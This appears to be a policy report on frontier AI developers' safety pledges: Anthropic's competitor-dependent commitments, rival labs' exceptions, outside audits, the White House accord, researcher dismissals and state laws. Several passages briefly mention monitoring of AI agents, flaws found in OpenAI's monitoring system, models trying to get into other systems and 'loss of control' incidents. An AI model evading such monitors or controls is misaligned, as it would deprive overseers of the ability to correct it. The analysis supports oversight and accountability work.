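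Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among his complaints about the company. Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility and pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made since. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a several-month lead. The policy does not appear to have required the delay, since Version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks. A company can evidently hold back a model without having pledged to, but its rivals then can't plan on it.

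Breaking with the old pledge seems to have done Anthropic little commercial harm. In November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The damage to its trust among safety researchers and potential recruits may have been greater, but nobody has measured that. If the overall harm was small, the old pledge constrained Anthropic less than many people had assumed.

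### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the commitments that replaced the pledge to pause. The table follows the policy's wording, with shorter names.

| Commitment | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
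| Matching | Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To equal or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Catch-up | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to equal it | Not necessarily |

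Anthropic's commitment to delay if it has a significant lead applies when a delay is least dangerous for the company, and it expires as the delay uses up the lead. Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead, needs four months to make its models safe enough, and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. If its rival keeps racing, the obligation ends after three months, one month before the work is finished. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the commitment may seldom apply. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about models that its competitors keep secret.

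Slowing down while ahead resembles the leading firm's behavior in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up and then both advance at a safe speed. Under Anthropic's policy, the obligation to wait ends before the rival catches up, and after it ends only the matching commitment could require a delay.

Anthropic's matching commitment does not apply if even one relevant competitor cannot show that it has contained catastrophic risk. Only competitors at or near the highly capable level are relevant, so a smaller developer that is years behind does not count. Suppose there are five relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. The chance that all five can do so is about 33%. If Anthropic also has only a 75% chance of getting strong evidence about each company that can make the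 argument, the chance that the commitment applies falls to about 8%.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a complaint from June about a similar promise, Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. The writer had dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would refuse. That prediction is fair, but Anthropic has a reason to require every rival to slow down, because delaying a careful developer may do little for public safety if a careless one is about to build an equally dangerous model. The pledge would have been stronger if it had required Anthropic to do something short of a delay when most of its competitors were careful.

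The catch-up commitment comes closest to Amodei's idea of a race to the top. A single competitor can trigger it, and the models involved don't have to be highly capable. Williams and Freund think it is valuable and want other companies to copy it. But it excludes safeguards that would be harder for Anthropic to adopt than they were for the competitor, and Anthropic promises only to try to catch up.

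These are minimum promises. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the appendix saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and described the change as a clarification. A promise to consider pausing adds little for a rival deciding whether to slow down.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have reached

The lead and matching commitments both depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which means that it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI helps to double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, by its measure of computing power and efficiency combined, so doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

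This threshold has turned out to be as hard to apply as the old ones. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July, when it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of double, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". On the same day as its review, METR published a broader report that put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic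 using AI to speed up its own development?*

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its judgement, which it said was uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. The lead commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could arguably apply already if Anthropic were far enough ahead. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and it does not appear to have announced whether either commitment is in force.

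Both commitments require judging competitors. If Anthropic and METR can study Anthropic's internal data for weeks and still disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold, Anthropic will find it much harder to judge other companies.

### When two companies wait for each other

Suppose that A and B are the only developers with highly capable models, and that both have adopted the matching commitment. Neither can yet make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Each is bound only if the other has made such an argument, so neither has any obligation. Both companies keep their word without improving their safeguards.

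If both companies already had strong safeguards, the same two clauses would help keep them in place, because each company would have to match the other. The clauses therefore have two stable outcomes, as in the assurance game, and do not move either company from the worse outcome to the better one. Talking would not directly change this, because A's obligation depends on evidence that B can show, and a promise to do better would not trigger it.

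Two companies could make their pledges depend on each other's signatures instead of conduct, so that neither has to go first. Companies A and B could each promise to meet a particular standard from 1 March if the other signs the same promise by 1 February. Some treaties work this way. The Paris Agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 parties, responsible for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. The companies would still need to check each other's compliance after 1 March, and an agreement to delay products could raise antitrust problems.

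When more companies are involved, they could also drop the requirement that all of them qualify. In the example with five competitors, the chance that at least four qualify is about 74%, compared with 33% for all five. Anthropic would then have to accept a delay while one careless competitor continued, the situation it rewrote its policy to avoid. Whether that is tolerable depends on how close that competitor is and how dangerous its models are.

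A company could also move first for a limited time and see who follows. Fudenberg and Koh's example suggests that this need not be ruinous if the company can quickly resume racing. Anthropic did something similar on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He called this "substantial" given how close the companies are, and said the delay would last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

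Anthropic delayed a model without asking rivals to do the same first, even though it had dropped its general pledge to pause nine months earlier. But the delay was a seriously flawed signal to those rivals because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule or would see training begin. The delay was probably real, since Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had recently postponed training by more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk. Rivals still could not tell how much the delay had slowed Anthropic down. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research runs also continued.

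OpenAI's leaders published their own statement within hours. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans. By early December, neither OpenAI nor any other rival appeared to have delayed its own training in response, though a few days is too short a time to call the attempt a failure.

Small steps may be easier than a large one. If every company adopted the catch-up commitment, each would copy the others' best affordable safeguards without waiting for the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues calculated a peer ceiling of 54% for safety frameworks, against a median of 18%, which gives a rough idea of how far copying could raise standards. Beyond 54%, companies would have nothing better to copy, so one would have to go first or a law would have to require more.

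### The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two closest competitors had written exceptions into their own commitments, in case a rival was careless, well before February 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

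Google DeepMind stated a vaguer condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers used them.

| Policy | Starting point | Possible effect of a careless rival | Limits on using the exception |
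|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strong safeguards | Anthropic lowers them | It must press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards | Google DeepMind may not adopt them | None in the wording on other developers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strong safeguards | OpenAI lowers them | Confirmation, public notice, little added risk, and safeguards above the rival's |
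| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans | The matching commitment does not apply | It must explain any reliance on comparisons with rivals |

OpenAI's exception avoids the deadlock because its safeguards stay in place while it waits for proof about a rival. The exception also requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 2. Two careful companies with this exception therefore could not keep weakening their safeguards by citing each other, but both could go down to just above the level of the most careless developer.

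The condition about overall risk protects less than it seems to. Once one dangerous system is on the market, OpenAI might reasonably conclude that lowering its own safeguards adds little risk. If five developers each reach that conclusion, the combined increase could be large. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards, so the chief executive could decide whether the conditions have been met.

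Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all adopted these exceptions within about six months. This is a form of convergence, but on a reason to do less. They may have copied one another, or the same competition may have led their lawyers and safety staff to similar wording.

### How rivals responded to the rewrite

Williams and Freund worried in March 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Four months later, the AI Safety Index found that four leading developers had weakened earlier commitments to pause. This fits their concern, but it does not show that Anthropic caused the others to weaken theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their exceptions about a year before Anthropic's version 3, and no company appears to have cited version 3 when loosening its own policy.

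By early December, no competitor appeared to have adopted Anthropic's combination of graded public goals and regular reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If some do so later, Anthropic's example will not be the only possible explanation. Williams and Freund note that California's law and the European code of practice already call for broadly similar information.

Researchers and advocates criticised the change publicly, but no rival developer seems to have joined them. Developers whose own policies had exceptions were in a weak position to complain. Some people at those companies agreed with Anthropic that nobody could safely stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Leo Gao, who wrote in July that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Anthropic's candour in February may have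 made such statements easier to make, but faster progress and a series of hacking incidents would have encouraged the same conclusion.

The latest version Anthropic appears to have published is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. It is considering another revision to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Under the current rules, Anthropic could publish that revision on the day it takes effect, which would leave a competitor relying on the old version no time to adjust.

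## Outside auditors and legal enforcement

Audits and laws can both discourage developers from announcing safety pledges they do not mean to keep. Audits can raise the chance of exposure, and laws against broken pledges can raise the penalty. Suppose a developer gains 5 units from a false pledge and loses 20 if someone exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the average gain is 5 − 20*q*, so the developer expects to lose once *q* exceeds one quarter.

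| Penalty for a false pledge worth 5 | Chance of exposure needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | Even certain exposure is not enough |
| 10 | More than 50% |
| 20 | More than 25% |
| 100 | More than 5% |

Audits and penalties depend on each other, because a company can ignore an audit if a bad result has no consequences, and it can ignore the threat of a heavy fine if nobody will ever learn what it did.

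Exposing a breach also takes several steps. Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of seeing the relevant records, a 60% chance of recognising the breach and a 50% chance of getting the finding to someone who will impose the penalty. The chance of all three is 24%, just too low to deter the false pledge. If the auditor could always publish, the chance of exposure would be 48%. Even a skilled auditor with good access may therefore fail to deter a company that controls what happens to the findings.

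The gain may also rise above 5. A company close to a decisive lead might gain 30 by secretly skipping its tests, and a penalty of 20 would not stop it even if exposure were certain.

### Checking a procedure and judging a system

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. In a compliance review, an outside reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risks.

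Suppose company A promised to spend three months testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance reviewer can check dates and test logs and interview staff. An adequacy reviewer has to decide whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, which is much harder. Company A could easily pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review.

Passing both would still not prove the model safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether test results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as systems act more independently and interact with one another.

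A compliance review may still help developers coordinate, because B mainly needs to know that A really did its three months of testing before deciding whether to match it. Homewood and colleagues point out that some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define the risk they will accept partly by what competitors have released, so evidence about a rival's conduct can affect their own. However, a compliance reviewer compares each company with its own framework, so both can pass even if A promised three months of testing and B promised one. A company with a vague framework can pass whatever it does.

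The evidence that reviews improve behaviour comes from other fields. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and a finding that staff may tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. They also rated six kinds of firm that could do the reviews, and none was strong in everything.

| Possible reviewer | Knowledge of frontier AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
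|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |

An accounting firm and an AI evaluator could work together, though it might be unclear who was responsible for a mistake. Any reviewer that depends on a large client has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if it also sells that client other services. Reviewers can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

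They also describe the least a company could do and still say it had commissioned a review. In this minimal version, the company publicly acknowledges the review and delays nothing, whatever the reviewer found. In the most thorough version, it publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimal version would barely increase the chance of exposure.

### Outside review at Anthropic

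Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for both kinds of review. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" and does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result. A breach can also go undetected for many months between yearly checks, and in the repeated game a long detection lag made cooperation harder to sustain.

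The external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports is more substantive. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and judge whether it contains enough information, its reasoning is sound and Anthropic's redactions to the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the company.

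The rules on independence are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic says it will also avoid teams whose success depends entirely on continued work for companies like itself. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer.

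The policy is weaker on when a review must happen. Anthropic has to commission one only if the Trust asks for it, or if the public version of a report on a "highly capable" model leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own staff or the Trust decide whether these conditions are met. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports by October, so the company has sometimes done more than the policy requires.

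A bad review would not automatically stop anything. Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The review would matter mainly if it embarrassed the company or the board chose to act on it.

### What evaluators may tell the public

METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

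That is not necessarily a failure, since auditors are useful partly because they let B learn whether A kept its word without seeing A's secrets. But B then has to rely on the auditor's judgement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a rival that doubts METR's reading cannot check it.

The summer pilot at OpenAI had less open terms. METR and Redwood Research published a broad summary and gave the company a private 61-page report on flaws in its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Both groups expected more transparency in the future.

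OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. But some of the work resembles consultancy more than auditing. ITPro reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

The format of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* may be the most promising one for comparing rival developers. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, which included non-public information only if participants had approved it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. Developers are easier to compare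 when they all answer the same questions than when each commissions a separate audit on its own terms. A remaining weakness is that participants control which of their non-public information is published.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 extended the promise of outside audits to developers that had shown less interest in them. The six executives who signed it were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times lists several people who attended the meeting without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the earlier White House and Seoul pledges.

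According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts by models to get into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
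3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

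The text originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on the dates below. The dates come from the White House's statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own group to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
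| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make part of a vague pledge easy to check. In January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But Stan notes that no date requires the auditors to finish their work. Oddly, a company can also hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards are internal, so each company could adopt different ones. The companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord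 on Thursday* (2026).

The accord leaves four important matters open, some of which Anthropic's policy settles for its own Risk Reports.

| Matter | White House accord | External review under Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Each company hires its own, with no stated approval by anyone else | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| What standard applies | None yet, though signatories will meet to develop standards | A list of topics, with no pass mark |
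| Whether findings become public | Not stated | Yes, except for confidential information |
| What follows a failure | The company should fix it, with no penalty if it does not | No automatic consequence |

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested an answer to the last of these. He says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. This would come much closer to a pledge backed by sanctions, but so far he has only raised the idea in an interview. The task force is due to report in early February, about 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

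Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the signatories' regular meetings could add to their antitrust risk, and that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave, orally and without details, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. Korbak believed the dismissal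 was really for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

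The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the investigation. Security staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved for this. The company said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press. Wang's case seems different, since she says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

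Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and a real leak would justify dismissal. But the firings could affect audits even if they were justified. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers also urged OpenAI in their letter to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

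Homewood and colleagues had listed such self-censorship among the main weaknesses of compliance reviews. Suppose five employees know about a breach and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to the auditor. The auditor then has about a 67% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 5%, the auditor's chance falls to about 23%, which is below the one quarter needed to deter the false pledge. The dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with outsiders. It admitted four assessors the following month, though a researcher told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to its employees.

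### How a voluntary pledge becomes enforceable

Safety pledges are voluntary, but in the United States a company that publishes a false one may be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Roughly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used this rule against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over claims that it had deceived users about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for violating an order. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency is now using its powers over unfair or deceptive practices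 to investigate AI developers.

The rule works best against precise statements, such as "We tested this model for three months," which are either true or false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company may have meant it at the time and changed its mind later. The accord's statement that companies "should" adopt controls is even harder to challenge. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, few of whom read safety frameworks. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force that agreed on the December dates, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His role could make the agency better informed about broken pledges, or more reluctant to embarrass companies that are cooperating with the White House.

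State laws enforce commitments more directly. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and forbids materially misleading statements about their compliance. Each company still writes its own framework, but if it breaks a promise published there, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The information below on the New York and Illinois laws comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

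| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

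Illinois's audits should raise the chance of exposure. California's whistleblower rules may too, but they protect staff who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators, so the rules may not protect an employee who reported the same dangers to METR.

The fines look small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. If breaking a pledge is worth $5 million to a company, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. Most of the deterrence would have to come from publicity, fines for multiple violations, or lawsuits. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents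 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

Legislation may soon close other gaps. Crowell & Moring report that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help settle who is qualified. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would add requirements on risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

### Whether companies promise less when promises bind

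A common objection to enforcement is that companies will respond by promising less. This can happen. Suppose A has a 20% chance of failing to keep a three-month testing pledge and a 5% chance of failing to keep a two-month one. If the penalty is 20 and the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected penalty is 2 for the three-month pledge and 0.5 for the two-month pledge. A will promise two months unless the longer pledge is worth at least 1.5 more in goodwill.

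The smaller promise could still be better for coordination. If B thinks an unenforced three-month pledge has a 50% chance of being kept and an enforced two-month pledge has a 95% chance, only the enforced pledge exceeds the 2/3 probability that B needed in the one-round assurance game.

Anthropic's rewritten policy, which took effect less than two months after SB 53, offers some evidence for the objection. In it, Anthropic describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments" and repeatedly says that it expects to meet a standard but cannot guarantee it. It also leaves legal duties that differ from the policy to separate documents. A company that does this can state its ambitions in one document and its enforceable minimum in another, although the bans on misleading statements may still apply to both.

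However, the timing is weak evidence. Anthropic gave other reasons for the rewrite, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all added exceptions to their policies for cases where rivals are careless before SB 53 became law. The AI Safety Index also provides contrary evidence, since its reviewers found that several companies had published fuller, though still incomplete, frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

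Anthropic has also made some promises firmer since the rewrite. In April it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews, and in July it required itself to disclose when it redacts a public report. These promises are about procedure, whereas the ones it softened were about outcomes, such as never training a model without adequate safeguards. One would expect roughly this pattern from a company that worries about being held to its word, since it controls its procedures much better than its results. One would also expect it from a company that had simply learned how hard the outcomes were to guarantee.

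The objection is strongest when a law requires companies to follow their own frameworks but sets few requirements for their content. A company can then reduce its legal risk by writing a weaker framework. A law that sets the minimum itself removes that option, but a badly chosen minimum can also do harm.

### When weak rules lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that invests in the safety of a general-purpose system and a specialist that can then add to that safety when adapting the system, for example for hospitals. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own safety work, and its cost grows with the square of the amount of safety it adds.

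In a simple example with invented numbers, each unit of safety brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and adding *x* units of safety costs a company *x*². With no regulation, each company adds 1 unit, because 2*x* − *x*² is highest at *x* = 1. The finished product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. The developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work, so safety falls to 1.6. The developer earns 3.2, slightly more than before. The specialist earns only 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market.

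| Rule | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Developer must reach 1.5 and specialist 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

When the law binds both companies, safety rises and both earn more than they would without it. Each would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law assures them of that. The researchers describe such regulation as a commitment device, which is what believable pledges are supposed to be. They find that the backfiring effect holds as long as the developer would have invested something without the rule and the specialist would have made a profit.

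The laws in California, New York and Illinois place their duties on large frontier developers, so they do not match the case that backfires in the model. The model also does not cover laws that bind some rival developers and exempt others, such as those below New York's revenue threshold. Such laws carry the risk described by the prisoner's dilemma, because an exempt company could release early while regulated companies are still testing. How serious this risk is depends on whether any exempt developer is close enough to the frontier to take regulated companies' customers.

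## Voluntary safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

AI developers made their first joint safety pledges in 2023, too recently for anyone to have measured their long-term effects. Two safety programmes in other industries have much longer records. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care ten years later. In each case, the companies agreed to regulate themselves after a disaster. The nuclear utilities inspected each other, while the chemical companies at first assessed their own compliance.

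### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry developed Responsible Care in response and launched it in 1985, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the programme in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore do little on its own about the industry's poor reputation.

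Every company in the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required activities but set no targets. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

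King and Lenox compared the toxic releases of American factories inside and outside a voluntary programme. They could do this because factories above a certain size must report their releases to the government whether or not they belong to such a programme. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI pledges. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

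The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Before 1990, members and non-members had been cutting theirs at about the same rate. The table, calculated from King and Lenox's regressions, shows how much each group's yearly rate of improvement then rose.

| What they compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 percentage points | 2 |
| Companies, allowing for lasting differences between them | 12 | 1 |
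| Plants | 13 | 6 |
| Plants, allowing for lasting differences between them | 19 | 11 |

The gap between the groups is statistically significant in all four rows. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined. Other changes after 1990 could also have affected the two groups differently, and the data cover only three years before the programme.

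King and Lenox also measured how each company's emissions compared with what its size and line of business would predict. On this measure members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies. That version of the test depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed that improvement.

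### Why poor performers join

A voluntary programme can suffer from adverse selection, attracting the companies with the worst records. Suppose protests and lawsuits cost a dirty company 10 a year and a clean one 2. Membership costs 3 and halves these losses, because outsiders assume that all members are responsible. Joining saves the dirty company 5, a net gain of 2. It would save the clean company only 1, so the clean company stays out. King and Lenox call the effect on outsiders a "smoke screen", and it lasts only as long as they cannot tell the members apart.

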